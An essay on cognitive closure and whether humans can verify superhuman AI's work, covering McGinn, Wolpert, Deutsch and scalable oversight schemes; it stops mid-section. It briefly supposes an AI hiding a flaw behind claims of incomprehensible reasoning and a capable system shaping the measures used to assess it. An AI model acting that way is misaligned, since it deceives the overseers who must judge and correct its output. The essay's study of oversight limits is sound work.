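# Cognitive closure and the verification of superhuman AI

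## What it means to be unable to think a thought, and what an overseer has to check

A type of mind is cognitively closed to some feature of the world if it can never form the concepts needed to understand that feature, however long it tries. The philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure" in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), which argues that people will never explain how brains produce consciousness. The idea now also matters for checking the work of AI systems, which outperform the best human experts in some domains. Somebody still has to decide whether to accept what these systems produce. If there are thoughts that no person can have, an AI's work might one day depend on them, and it is unclear how anyone could then tell a good answer from a bad one.

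The difficulty already arises between two groups of humans. The wiki entry *strong uncontainability* gives the example of asking someone from the 10th century how to cool a house. They might suggest moving somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room. If they were given a correct blueprint of an air conditioner, they could study every line and still have no reason to expect cool air, because the machine depends on facts they lack, such as how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* has a similar case, but adds that the sketch fails to convince only as long as nobody runs the machine or explains how it works.

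Suppose an AI submits a plan of this sort to a committee. The plan is correct, but it depends on a concept that no person has. The committee members may be ignorant, like the 10th-century reader, who could have learned the physics from a patient teacher. Or they may be more like a chimpanzee looking at the air conditioner, to whom no teacher could explain it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the concepts that a machine uses and people don't yet understand into two groups. People could learn some of them, given effort or a good explanation. The rest are "alien concepts", which matter to the machine's computation but resist any translation into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that neural networks have few or none of these. They offer no argument for this, though they think that research into the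 inner workings of networks more or less presupposes it.

### The definition of closure

In McGinn's definition, a type of mind M is cognitively closed to a property P (or a theory T) if and only if M's "concept-forming procedures" cannot yield a grasp of P (or an understanding of T). Closure is therefore relative to a type of mind, and a monkey may grasp what a rat cannot. Monkeys presumably cannot conceive of electrons, but electrons still exist and there is nothing magical about them.

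McGinn adds that a mind can sense a problem but be closed to its solution. He imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. It could wonder what makes solid things solid but never find the answer, because it could not form the idea of an atom. Similarly, an overseer, the person or group who must decide whether to accept an AI's output, could ask a question without being able to understand the AI's answer.

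Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, drew out three conditions that are implicit in McGinn's account.

- The source of the limit must be cognitive. Nobody can observe what lies beyond the edge of the visible universe, but no other creature in our location could either, so the obstacle is where we are and has nothing to do with how we think. The same goes for a truly random event, which even a godlike mind could not predict with certainty.
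- The limit must hold in principle. People will never find out a great many things for want of time, money or interest, and none of that counts.
- Access must be wholly absent. A mind that is closed to P cannot come up with a true theory of P at all.

Cognitive closure is a demanding standard, and much of what makes AI output hard to judge does not meet it. A proof that would take a lifetime to read is too long for anyone to check in practice, but it is not cognitively closed to its readers. An overseer with a deadline next week would be stuck with either such a proof or a concept that human minds cannot form, but more time or better tools would help only with the proof.

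### Access, tools and kinds of limit

"Understanding" is an ambiguous word, and Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, split it in two. Representational access is the ability to form an accurate theory or description of some part of the world. Imaginative understanding is an intuitive grasp of a theory one already has. (In 2017 Vlerick and Boudry had called the lack of such a grasp "psychological closure"; the later paper calls it "imaginative closure".)

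A tesseract is the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Its corners are the points whose four coordinates are each 0 or 1, so it has 2⁴ = 16 corners. Four edges meet at every corner and each edge joins two corners, so it has 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges. Anyone can follow this arithmetic, but probably no one can picture a tesseract the way most people can picture a cube.

People can also understand a theory that is false, such as Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun circles the earth. So an overseer learns little about whether an AI's explanation is true from feeling that they understand it, or from being baffled by it.

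Another ambiguity is whose limits are in question. Human eyes cannot detect ultraviolet light, but people have built instruments that turn it into something eyes can see. Whether people are closed to ultraviolet depends on whether the instruments count. Boudry and colleagues make the same point about thinking. No scientist could model the climate in their head, and none has to, because scientists can rely on mathematics and computers for most of the work. Boudry and colleagues call such aids scaffolding, and they include other people among them. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, though the community of physicists does.

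The scaffolded mind is surely the relevant one for oversight, since nobody proposes that overseers work without paper, colleagues or software. But the obvious scaffold for judging a very capable AI is another AI, which the overseer then needs some reason to trust.

Limits on understanding can also be hard or soft. A hard limit is a definite point past which no effort helps. Boudry and colleagues think a soft limit is more likely, and compare it to a swamp, where each step takes more effort than the last but progress never becomes impossible. An overseer who has so far failed to understand a body of AI work may find it hard to tell which kind of limit they face, since either could explain the failure.

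### Producing, following, checking and relying

Around 1960 Carl Pomerance, later a leading number theorist, sat a school mathematics contest in which he had five minutes to factor 8,051. He was fairly sure he could try every possible divisor up to the square root, which is about 90. But he suspected a trick, spent a couple of minutes looking for it, went back to plain division too late and missed the problem. As Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, explains, the trick is to notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49:

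8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) = 83 × 97

Finding a number's factors takes luck or labour, but checking them takes one multiplication, and the person checking need not know how they were found. The gap between the two tasks grows with the size of the number. An estimate published in a 1970s magazine column said that one 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years to factor. It was factored in 1994, and a computer can check the factors almost instantly. Pomerance's conclusion, which matters a great deal for AI, is that mathematicians can use factoring methods that nobody has proved to work in general, because anyone can test the factor that comes out.

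Discussions of AI oversight often conflate four achievements. In this example, *producing* the reasoning means finding the factors. *Following* it means seeing how the difference of two squares leads to them. *Checking* the answer means multiplying 83 by 97. *Relying* on a checker means accepting the result because a calculator or a careful friend did the multiplication, and having good grounds to trust that checker.

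Following an argument and checking it are the easiest pair to confuse, because people tend to do both at once when the argument is short. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, separate them using Henri Poincaré's observation that most people who study a proof want to know why the steps come in that order, as well as whether each one is correct.

Gupta and Pruthi's sharpest example is Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 is a sum of two squares. For such a prime *p*, Zagier considers all triples of positive whole numbers (x, y, z) for which x² + 4yz = *p*. For 13, these are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). He gives a rule that pairs the triples off and always leaves exactly one over, so the number of triples is odd. Swapping y and z gives a second way to pair them. Since the number of triples is odd, some triple must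 be its own partner under this swap, so it has y = z and *p* = x² + (2y)². For 13, that triple is (3, 1, 1), and 13 = 9 + 4. Each step is easy to confirm, yet Gupta and Pruthi report that many mathematicians who can verify the proof struggle to understand it. The proof doesn't show why anyone would think of those triples or the first pairing.

Most people get most of their knowledge by relying on others, so relying is not inferior in itself. It does need grounds, usually a track record. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that people can reasonably defer to a body whose reasoning they cannot reconstruct, such as a central bank, provided they can judge its results for themselves. He thinks this deference is harder to justify when the body is vastly more capable than the people judging it. Its actions change the world in ways that make it hard to estimate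 what would have happened otherwise, and it may be able to shape the measures people use to assess it.

Agreement among several checkers is a common reason to trust a result, but it can mislead. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a manuscript in which GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof of a conjecture and Codex, another OpenAI system, reviewed it. OSVerify, an AI tool for refereeing papers, then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro fixed it, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex raised no objection to the new version. OSVerify then found a second error, fatal to the argument, which those three reviews had missed.

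Cognitive closure would affect some of these four achievements much more than others. People who are closed to a concept cannot produce reasoning that uses it or fully follow such reasoning. They may still be able to check the result, or to rely on something that has checked it. The 10th-century householder who cannot understand the blueprint can have someone build the machine and then stand in front of it to test whether it works.

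An overseer can test a claim without understanding the reasoning behind it, but only if they understand the claim itself and the test is safe to run. "This room will get cooler" is a claim an overseer can understand. If a claim is about a concept the overseer cannot grasp, its proof could be flawless and the overseer still wouldn't know what had been proved. Park (2026) makes a related point in *Automation Without Understanding*, that a formal proof can be valid and still rest on false premises or correctly answer a badly specified question. Safety matters because a test can fail. Trying out an air conditioner does no harm if it doesn't work, but people cannot safely try out a plan whose failure would be permanent.

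### Opacity and incomprehensibility

When people say they cannot understand an AI's reasoning, they may mean that they cannot see it, which Rost calls opacity, or that they cannot follow it, which he calls incomprehensibility. His example of pure opacity is COMPAS, a program that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use it in sentencing, provided they were warned about its limits. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, and its workings were hidden only because the developer claimed them as a trade secret. Incomprehensible reasoning would be beyond what human minds can follow even if every step were visible.

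Rost regards opacity as an engineering problem that better tools may solve, although COMPAS suggests that the obstacle can just as well be legal. He expects any superintelligent system to be usually incomprehensible, because he thinks its advantage would come from mental operations people cannot perform. This seems too quick. A computer factors numbers far better than Pomerance did at school because it does a huge number of steps, each of which a schoolchild could follow. It is unclear how much of an AI's superiority is of that kind and how much comes from concepts closed to people, and the answer could differ between domains.

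### Oversight schemes, and why the question has become pressing

An oversight scheme is a procedure meant to let an overseer correctly judge a more capable AI's work. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues, who describe it as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. Some schemes give the weaker overseer more computing power, while others have two capable AIs argue against each other and let the overseer judge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists both approaches and warns that they might not scale to superhuman systems.

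Much of this research is aimed at training, where a model learns from the overseer's judgements. Once a model is in use, the overseer is often just one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out. The schemes have mostly stayed in the laboratory. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no known documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

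AI is already producing work that needs judging, and in one recent case people could both check and follow its reasoning. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured an upper limit. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture, using methods from a distant part of number theory. According to Park, a companion paper published the same day by nine mathematicians verified the argument and discussed, simplified and somewhat improved it to put it into terms their colleagues could use.

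People may not always be able to both verify an AI's work and understand it. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao asks what happens when an AI generates a long proof that passes verification but that nobody understands, including the people who prompted the AI.

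## Arguments that human understanding has fixed limits

Some philosophers and scientists, whom Owen Flanagan named the new mysterians, think that certain things will always baffle people because of how human minds work. These limits would be permanent, unlike a proof that nobody understands today but that might be routine for students in fifty years. The new mysterians argue from different premises, which matter for overseeing AI. If every finite mind has the same limits, an AI gets stuck in the same place as its overseer, so the worrying case is a limit that human minds have and an AI lacks.

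### The structure of finite minds

The most general argument comes from Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Boudry and colleagues report it as two premises and a conclusion.

1. Every finite mind has some built-in structure.
2. That structure constrains which representations the mind can process.
3. So there are thoughts that a finite mind, such as a human one, can never think.

Fodor argues that the idea of a mind with no fixed limits on what it can understand is incoherent. His argument doesn't depend on how a mind came about, so it applies to AIs as well as people.

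The second premise is ambiguous, because a fixed structure can limit a machine in different ways. An adding machine can only add, but a digital computer can run any program that fits in its memory, and its structure mainly affects how it does a task and how long that takes. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals may be like adding machines and people more like computers, which fail only at tasks that demand infinite resources. Fodor would have to show that human thought has the adding machine's kind of limit, which doesn't follow from the fact that brains are finite.

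People also acquire concepts by deferring to one another. Someone who knows almost no physics can still ask whether protons contain quarks, because physicists settle what the word "quark" refers to. If deferring to experts and instruments is enough for having a concept, then the structure of an individual mind may not rule out any concept. But having a concept this way does little to help an overseer follow an argument that uses it, and if the AI is the only expert on the concept, the overseer has nobody else to defer to.

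The linguist Noam Chomsky divides open questions into problems, which people can in principle solve, and mysteries, which they cannot. He uses the term "science-forming faculty" for whatever capacities people use to do science. He argues that this faculty is part of human biology and, like all biological capacities, has a limited scope, so some aspects of nature must fall outside it. Chomsky calls this a truism. He also thinks the limits are fortunate, because a mind without them would have no internal structure and could achieve nothing by inquiry.

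This may well be right, but it doesn't help anyone tell mysteries from problems that are merely unsolved. Boudry and colleagues also complain that Chomsky uses "mystery" sometimes for a question that science cannot answer and sometimes for a phenomenon that people cannot understand. He overlooks a third possibility, in which science progresses beyond what people can understand. Advanced AI could bring this about by giving people a correct theory that none of them can grasp.

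### Evolution and the cost of intelligence

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued on evolutionary grounds in *How the Mind Works* (1997) that there is no reason to expect that human minds can grasp every truth. Natural selection produces solutions that are good enough for an organism's immediate surroundings, and it tends to eliminate resource-intensive abilities that don't help the organism reproduce. Human ancestors could reproduce without understanding the universe at large.

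This conclusion removes one reason for confidence without giving a reason to expect failure on any particular question. Other philosophers draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts, arguing that brains use so much energy that they would not have evolved unless they made the world intelligible. But brains could have evolved because they helped our ancestors make sense of prey, weather and other people, which is little evidence either way about whether we can understand cosmology.

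*What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (Wolpert, 2022) presents a stronger version. David Wolpert, of the Santa Fe Institute, first observes that high abstract intelligence has been very rare in the history of life, and that its highest level rose very slowly for vast stretches of time. He prefers a simple explanation, that the drawbacks of intelligence usually outweigh its benefits to an organism. Weight for weight, the brain uses more energy than any other organ except the heart and the liver. He finds it implausible that intelligent brains are rare because they are so complicated that natural selection needs about a billion years to produce one. Vision, immune defences and the ability to pick out one voice in a crowd also involve very complicated mechanisms, yet they are common. He then argues roughly as follows.

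1. Natural selection removes costly mental abilities unless they help an organism survive in its niche, or are by-products of abilities that do.
2. Some abilities that meet neither condition for humans are essential to a complete science and mathematics.
3. So people lack those abilities, and human science can never fully describe reality.

The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise, which Wolpert introduces only as a "simple assumption". The history of science gives some reason to doubt that premise. Hunter-gatherers had no use for particle physics, but humans eventually developed it, so the by-products of useful abilities evidently extend far beyond the original uses.

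Wolpert suggests that people got from the savanna to modern physics by using their original abilities to make tools for thinking, which then helped them make better tools. But he doubts that this feedback loop has added any wholly new kind of ability. The progress looks enormous to people, but he thinks it may be tiny compared with what remains out of reach.

Boudry and colleagues test evolutionary arguments of this sort by imagining extraterrestrial anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors observe that humans evolved among medium-sized objects, in weak gravity, and never travelled near the speed of light. They predict that humans will never understand curved space-time or quantum wave functions unless their biology changes. The prediction would have been wrong, because humans have come to understand both although their biology has hardly changed since then.

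This is a good objection to inferring closure directly from the conditions in which people evolved. It is much weaker evidence about how far human understanding will eventually extend, because all its examples are discoveries people have made, and truths beyond human minds, if there are any, could not be among them.

### The induction over other species

Wolpert also makes a purely statistical argument. Billions of other species have existed, and none had the mental abilities needed to understand reality fully, since none could understand even the parts that human science covers. Humans are the only species whose status is unknown, and he infers from the long run of deficient species that humans are almost certainly deficient too.

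He appeals to Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that something will happen again from how often it has happened so far. Suppose that a fraction *p* of species are deficient, and that at the outset every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance that *n* species in a row are deficient is then the average of *pⁿ*, which is 1/(*n* + 1). The chance that *n* + 1 in a row are deficient is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that the next species is deficient, given that the first *n* were:

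P(next species deficient) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

With a billion species, the chance that humans escape is about one in a billion. Wolpert admits that the argument is crude.

The same calculation would also give odds of a billion to one against things humans have already done, such as writing a book or discovering that there is no largest prime number, because no other species has done them. The rule works only if the next case is like the earlier ones in every respect known to matter, and here it isn't. Humans have language, writing and a store of knowledge that grows from one generation to the next, and science depends on all of these. A sample of species that lack them is good evidence about other minds that lack them. If one counts only species with language and science, and leaves out humans as the case in question, the sample is empty. With *n* = 0 the rule gives a probability of 1/2,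 which only reflects its starting assumption of ignorance. Species also share ancestors, so a billion of them amount to far fewer than a billion independent trials.

A second argument from natural history starts from Wolpert's observation that the combined range of mental abilities of all species has grown over evolutionary time. If it keeps growing, future organisms will have kinds of ability that no living species has. That seems likely enough, but a new kind of ability need not let an organism grasp new truths. For example, people can work out the physics of echoes without being able to find their way by echo as bats do.

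The comparison with animals supports only a claim about possibility. Some minds are closed to things that others can understand, so it would not be strange if human minds were closed to something too. McGinn takes little more than this from the comparison. He says that "total cognitive openness" is not guaranteed for human beings, and he argues separately that they are closed to the explanation of consciousness.

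### Mathematics and the form of human language

Wolpert's most original argument begins with the observation that mathematics has the same form as human language. Every mathematical statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite set, such as the five symbols in "1 + 1 = 2". Every proof is a finite sequence of such statements, and physicists state their theories in mathematics. Wolpert thinks it would be remarkable luck if a means of communication that developed for chatting around the campfire could also capture all of reality. He finds it at least as plausible that language captures only a sliver and that people cannot conceive of the rest. An ant that could represent the world only as scent trails might likewise believe that scent trails could represent everything.

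Wolpert speculates about what a less restricted mathematics would be like. Its proofs might have infinitely many steps, or steps that form a continuum, like the points on a line. Mathematicians already study logics with infinitely long sentences, but Wolpert replies that they do so in finite papers, using finite proofs. In his view, they refer to these structures without comprehending them.

Anyone who gives that reply concedes a lot, because if people can refer to an infinite structure and prove true things about it, they have representational access to it, even if nobody grasps it intuitively. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, for example, takes only a few lines. The finite form of mathematics does leave some things out. There are more real numbers than finite strings of symbols, so no language built from such strings can give each real number its own name. But it is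 unclear whether science needs all those names.

For oversight, it is more important that today's AI systems have the same restriction. A language model reads and writes finite strings of symbols, and the computer it runs on stores everything in that form. If this restriction keeps people from understanding part of reality, it presumably keeps the AI from understanding it too. Wolpert mentions computers that would not have this restriction, but nobody has built one.

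Some of Wolpert's other arguments use known results about the limits of formal systems. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a computer could list leaves some true statements unprovable. Adding one of these statements as an axiom gives a stronger system, which has unprovable truths of its own, so the sequence of stronger systems never ends. Wherever human reasoning falls in such a sequence, there are stronger systems above it. But Wolpert sets these results aside because people can describe this kind of limit, and he is more interested in things they cannot even conceive of.

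### McGinn's conjecture about how people understand

McGinn goes further than the others by proposing what in human thinking causes the limit. In his 1993 book *Problems in Philosophy*, he conjectures that people understand things only by breaking them down into simple elements and finding the laws by which the elements combine. He calls this "Combinatorial Atomism with Lawlike Mappings", or CALM. For instance, people understand why water is liquid in terms of how its molecules move and interact. McGinn thinks consciousness does not arise from the parts of the brain in this way. If both claims are true, people cannot understand how it arises, even though the explanation is entirely natural.

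Both claims are hard to establish. Quantum entanglement counts against the first. When two particles are entangled, a full description of each one separately leaves out facts about the pair, yet physicists have an excellent theory of entanglement. Boudry and colleagues point out that to establish the second, McGinn needs to know about the nature of consciousness, how the human mind works, and why the two don't match. His own position doesn't allow anyone to know that much about consciousness. Boudry and colleagues also regard CALM as speculation with little connection to current cognitive science. McGinn calls closure "a biological law" in *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, but says the suggested explanations of it are not very impressive.

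In his 1989 paper, McGinn assumes that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness and asks how people could find it. Introspection acquaints them with their experiences, but not with how these depend on the brain. The senses present things laid out in space, and McGinn thinks that no spatial property could explain an experience. The remaining option is to infer the property from what the senses reveal. He rejects this option using a principle of homogeneity, which holds that the concepts that explain physical observations are themselves physical. People get the concept of a molecule, for example, by imagining much smaller versions of ordinary objects. Scientists can explain everything they observe in the brain without mentioning consciousness, so nothing they observe would lead them to the property that explains it.

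Vlerick and Boudry object that McGinn infers from people's bafflement about consciousness that they can't explain it. In the 1993 book, he describes the emergence of consciousness as "numbingly difficult" to make sense of and says that the head spins. He then concludes that people will never find the true theory. But people can find a true theory and still be baffled by it, as many physicists are by quantum mechanics.

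The charge is a little less fair to the 1989 paper, because the homogeneity principle is about how people form theories, not how the theories feel. But the paper's argument still relies partly on bafflement. McGinn thinks no observable property of the brain could be the answer because people would "always be baffled" about how it produced consciousness, but the correct answer could also leave them baffled. He also grants that the long failure to solve the problem is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive".

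His most convincing example is a smaller one, that someone blind from birth cannot grasp what it is like to see red, and no human can conceive of what a bat experiences when it echolocates. If this is right, some kinds of mind cannot form certain concepts. Yet biologists can study how a bat catches a moth, and test their account, without sharing the bat's experience. Similarly, an overseer could test what an AI had done without any idea of what it was like to be one.

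### What thinking tools can change

Boudry and colleagues' main reply to all these arguments is that people can keep inventing aids to thought (scaffolding) and combining them in new ways. They conclude that anyone who says humans will never solve a certain problem has to show that no possible combination of aids would help, including aids not yet invented.

Their test case is quantum mechanics, perhaps the theory most notorious for making no sense. Physicists usually describe a quantum state with complex numbers called amplitudes. The squared size of an amplitude gives the probability of a particular measurement result, and the relative phases produce quantum interference. Nothing in ordinary life is much like an amplitude. Beginners have to trust the mathematics and calculate carefully to get even trivial results, but experts can often sense that a conclusion is wrong before they can say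 why, and guess roughly what a calculation will show.

Metaphors help people understand quantum mechanics. "Superposition" suggests things stacked on top of each other, "entanglement" suggests tangled rope, and ordinary waves are a good guide to much quantum behaviour. One metaphor can also build on another. Ernest Rutherford likened the atom to the solar system, an idea that had once seemed bizarre itself. Isaac Newton had made planetary orbits easier to understand by imagining a cannonball shot horizontally from a very high mountain.

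This is good evidence that people's intuitive grasp can grow once they have a correct theory, and it supports comparing human limits to a swamp rather than a wall. It is weaker evidence that people can always find the theory. Wolpert could reply that every aid in the story enlarged an ability people already had, though he accepts that new devices, or implants connected to the brain, might one day do more than that.

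A "swamp", where understanding is slow and difficult but still possible, could also be a serious obstacle to oversight. Physicists have had about a century to get used to quantum mechanics. An AI could produce unfamiliar theories much faster than people could develop a feel for them, even if people could eventually learn each one with patient teaching. Boudry and colleagues accept that some future theories may be beyond everyone's intuitive grasp.

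Neither side can fully meet the other's demand for proof, because a mysterian would have to survey every possible tool and an optimist would have to show that tools will always be enough. Vlerick and Boudry concede that refuting McGinn's argument does not show that human minds can understand everything, or even the problems on his list.

### Whether a closed mind could tell

In a 2019 article for The Conversation, Boudry recalls that the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected in a public debate to the way mysterians compare people with other animals. Dennett argued that a dog will never find out whether there is a largest prime, but it doesn't understand the question either, whereas people can ask such questions, discuss them and gradually improve them. He later added that anyone who frames a question and calls it unanswerable has already begun the kind of inquiry that might answer it.

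People can ask questions whose answers they are unable to understand. McGinn imagines a mind that cannot form the idea of an atom but can still wonder about solidity. Asking a question takes only a rough idea of what an answer would have to do, and the answer may depend on concepts the person asking doesn't have. Dennett is right that framing a question starts an inquiry, but the inquiry may still fail. Overseers therefore can't assume that they have some hope of understanding the answer to every question they can ask.

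Uriah Kriegel raised an objection similar to Dennett's in 2003. Demircioğlu (2016), in *On an argument from analogy for the possibility of human cognitive closure*, answers both by distinguishing linguistic from non-linguistic closure. On this view, the objection does not affect the analogy with animals' non-linguistic closure. For example, a dog that wants to get through a gate but never works out the latch seems to have a problem, even though it has no words for it. If the distinction holds, it defends the possibility of human closure, but it does not restore Wolpert's odds of a billion to one, because language may still let people solve problems that defeat every other species. Kriegel also argued directly against McGinn's view, and *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism* rejects both that argument and his objection to the analogy.

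Even a mind that notices a problem may be unable to tell why it is stuck. People might fail to explain consciousness because human minds cannot grasp the explanation, because they need another century, or because the question is a bad one. Vlerick and Boudry compare it to asking how an immortal soul enters and leaves a body. Nobody should expect a scientific answer to that, because the question assumes something false.

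Boudry and colleagues think Kriegel describes a more consistent mysterianism than McGinn's, in which people don't know why some things seem mysterious to them. But people who don't know why a problem baffles them have no grounds for blaming cognitive closure.

Wolpert raises the possibility that people cannot even sense what they are missing. A single-celled paramecium has no concept of a question, let alone an answer. Human minds might lack ideas just as basic, and further questioning might never reveal them. Boudry accepts that such unknowns could exist, but he says that nothing can be said about them and that it is arrogant to insist that some will stay unknown. McGinn (2014), in *Mysterianism Revisited*, maintains that "we can speak of what we cannot know". Both can be right, since people can say that such things may exist without being able to identify one.

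Evidence of limits on human understanding might also come from outside human thought. Wolpert notes that other animals can see the effects of human science without understanding the science. People might likewise see an AI reliably do things that nobody can explain. This would be good evidence that the AI knew something they didn't, but not that they could never learn it.

Wolpert expects that people will one day have far more capable successors, perhaps artificial ones, and proposes putting the question to them. Their answer would be awkward evidence for an overseer, who would have to rely on the system under examination. An AI might truthfully report that its reasoning used an idea no human could grasp, but an AI hiding a flaw could say the same thing.

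### Limits that people and AI might share

If the arguments for limits are sound, Fodor's shows that every finite mind, including any AI, is closed to something. McGinn distinguishes relative closure, where some possible minds can solve a problem that others cannot, from absolute closure, where no possible mind can. Arithmetic is only relatively closed, because people can do it and armadillos can't. McGinn would not be surprised if the mind–body problem turned out to be absolutely closed. In that case no AI could solve it, and no overseer would ever have to judge a correct solution. He also thinks that a large increase in general intelligence would not be enough to solve it if the mind still formed its concepts from perception and introspection. So an AI could be far more intelligent than people and still face some of the same closures.

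Wolpert's argument from the evolutionary disadvantages of intelligence gives the clearest reason to expect the abilities of AI systems and humans to differ, because AI systems did not evolve under the same pressures as human brains. But it doesn't identify any ability that people lack, so an overseer can't use it to determine whether designing a drug or proving a theorem would ever require one.

In his one example involving AI, he imagines networks of AIs that trade through smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreements automatically, and says that people will be unable to predict the results even in theory. This relies on the mathematical fact that no general method can work out what every possible program will do. That fact holds for AIs as well as for people, so it doesn't put the AIs' reasoning beyond human understanding. The case for some limit on human thought is fairly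 strong, but we can't tell from these arguments where the limit lies, and everything useful that AIs work out could still fall within it.

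## Arguments that people can understand anything that can be explained

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks people can understand anything that can be explained, given enough time and memory. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls such minds universal explainers. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. In his reply, which the forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes at length, Deutsch argues that if brains are merely too slow or too small, people can use computers, as they have long used pencil and paper. If no such aid would help, Rees is in effect claiming that the world cannot be explained, which Deutsch thinks is no better than believing in the supernatural.

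Deutsch developed the argument further in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), an essay on AI, and in *David Deutsch* (2022), a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He told Patel that the argument has a hardware half, about what brains can compute, and a software half, about how minds create explanations. Only the hardware half rests on a mathematical result.

### What a universal computer can do

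In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, one square at a time, following a table of rules. A simple one might have two rules: if the square holds a stroke, move one square to the right; if the square is blank, write a stroke and stop. If this machine starts at the left end of a row of three strokes, it passes over all three and writes a fourth, so it adds one.

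Anyone can imitate the machine with pencil and paper by copying out the tape, looking up the rule for the current square and following it. The same procedure works for any Turing machine, however long its table. Turing showed that a single machine can also imitate any other by reading the other machine's table from its own tape. Such a machine is called universal because, with enough tape and time, it can carry out any computation that any other Turing machine can. Ordinary computers are universal apart from their limited memory.

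Deutsch's argument about hardware then goes roughly like this.

1. Every mind, whether human, alien or artificial, is a computation that some physical thing carries out.
2. A universal computer can carry out any such computation, given enough time and memory.
3. Human brains are universal, since a person can follow a universal machine's rules by mental arithmetic.
4. So human brains can carry out the computations of any other mind, subject only to limits of speed and memory.

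He adds that technology can make up any difference in speed and memory. The first two premises depend on the principle, named after him, that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. This principle could be false, but nobody has found a physical process that violates it.

One objection is that an alien brain could have a specialised part that ours lack. In reply, Deutsch imagines someone born without whatever part of the brain produces love, or mathematical insight. That part affects the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that computed the same signals could do its job, and the person could then feel love. This seems right, but it partly supports McGinn, who defined closure relative to a type of mind. If people would need a new brain part to grasp an idea, then people as they are now are closed to it, and few overseers would agree to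 have a part implanted in order to review a proof.

### Running a program and understanding it

Suppose an alien has a theory that baffles everyone on Earth, and somebody writes down the workings of its brain as a table of rules. If Deutsch is right about hardware, a person with enough time and paper could carry out every step of the alien's thinking. But they might learn nothing about the theory, because they would only be looking up rules and copying symbols, as with the three strokes.

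The philosopher John Searle described a similar situation in his 1980 Chinese Room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rulebook that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in response to the ones that come in. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea what they mean. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Many critics reply that the man is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper does understand Chinese. This dispute hardly matters for oversight, because both sides agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, and an overseer in his position would not know what they were approving.

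A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* uses the Ackermann function to argue that computing a result is different from understanding it. The function follows a simple rule, but its values grow so fast that A(5, 5) has far more digits than the observable universe has atoms. With an infinite notebook and unlimited time, the commenter could probably compute A(5, 5), but would be no closer to understanding it in the sense of fitting it into a picture of the world. People also understand many things they have never computed.

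Deutsch himself gives an example in Sana's *David Deutsch* (2025), another podcast interview. Grover's algorithm lets a quantum computer search an unsorted list of a million entries in about a thousand steps. Deutsch can work through the algorithm line by line and prove that it works, but he says he has no intuition of why it does. In Boudry and colleagues' terms, he has an accurate theory of the algorithm without imaginative understanding. If this can happen to a founder of quantum computing with a short algorithm that a human invented, overseers should expect it to happen to them often.

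He also told Patel he would guess that an ape could have a fully human intellect if somebody changed its neurons to hold the right program. If so, apes fail to understand quantum theory mainly because they lack that program. Universal hardware therefore doesn't guarantee understanding, and people might also lack a program they need to understand some things.

Critics also object that no brain is universal. Turing's universal machine has an unlimited tape and can run any program, whereas a brain has finite memory and nobody can wipe it and load a new mind. A commenter on the forum post suggests that a fixed structure, such as Chomsky's proposed innate grammar, might permanently constrain human thought.

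The point about memory is weak, because people can store more on paper or disk as they need it, just as a laptop's owner can add to its finite memory. The point about reprogramming is more serious. People can carry out a new program by following written rules, without any change to their brains, but then they are like the person in Searle's room, who follows rules without understanding. To think the alien's thoughts, they might have to change how their brains form ideas, which extra paper wouldn't do.

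Deutsch distinguishes understanding from computing. He treats the ability to explain as a further kind of universality, which depends on the program. So the hardware half of his argument removes only one possible obstacle to understanding, and his case depends on the software half.

### Whether there is only one kind of explainer

Deutsch takes his account of explanation from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that people form theories by guessing and then looking for faults in their guesses, rather than by extracting theories from observations or receiving them from teachers. In his 2019 essay, Deutsch applies this to learning by imitation, for example from someone who cuts a groove in some wood and gathers dry kindling to put in it. The movements don't reveal their purpose, so the learner has to guess what each one is for. Bayesian updating adjusts one's confidence in existing guesses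 as evidence comes in, but it cannot supply a new guess.

The argument about software can be put as follows.

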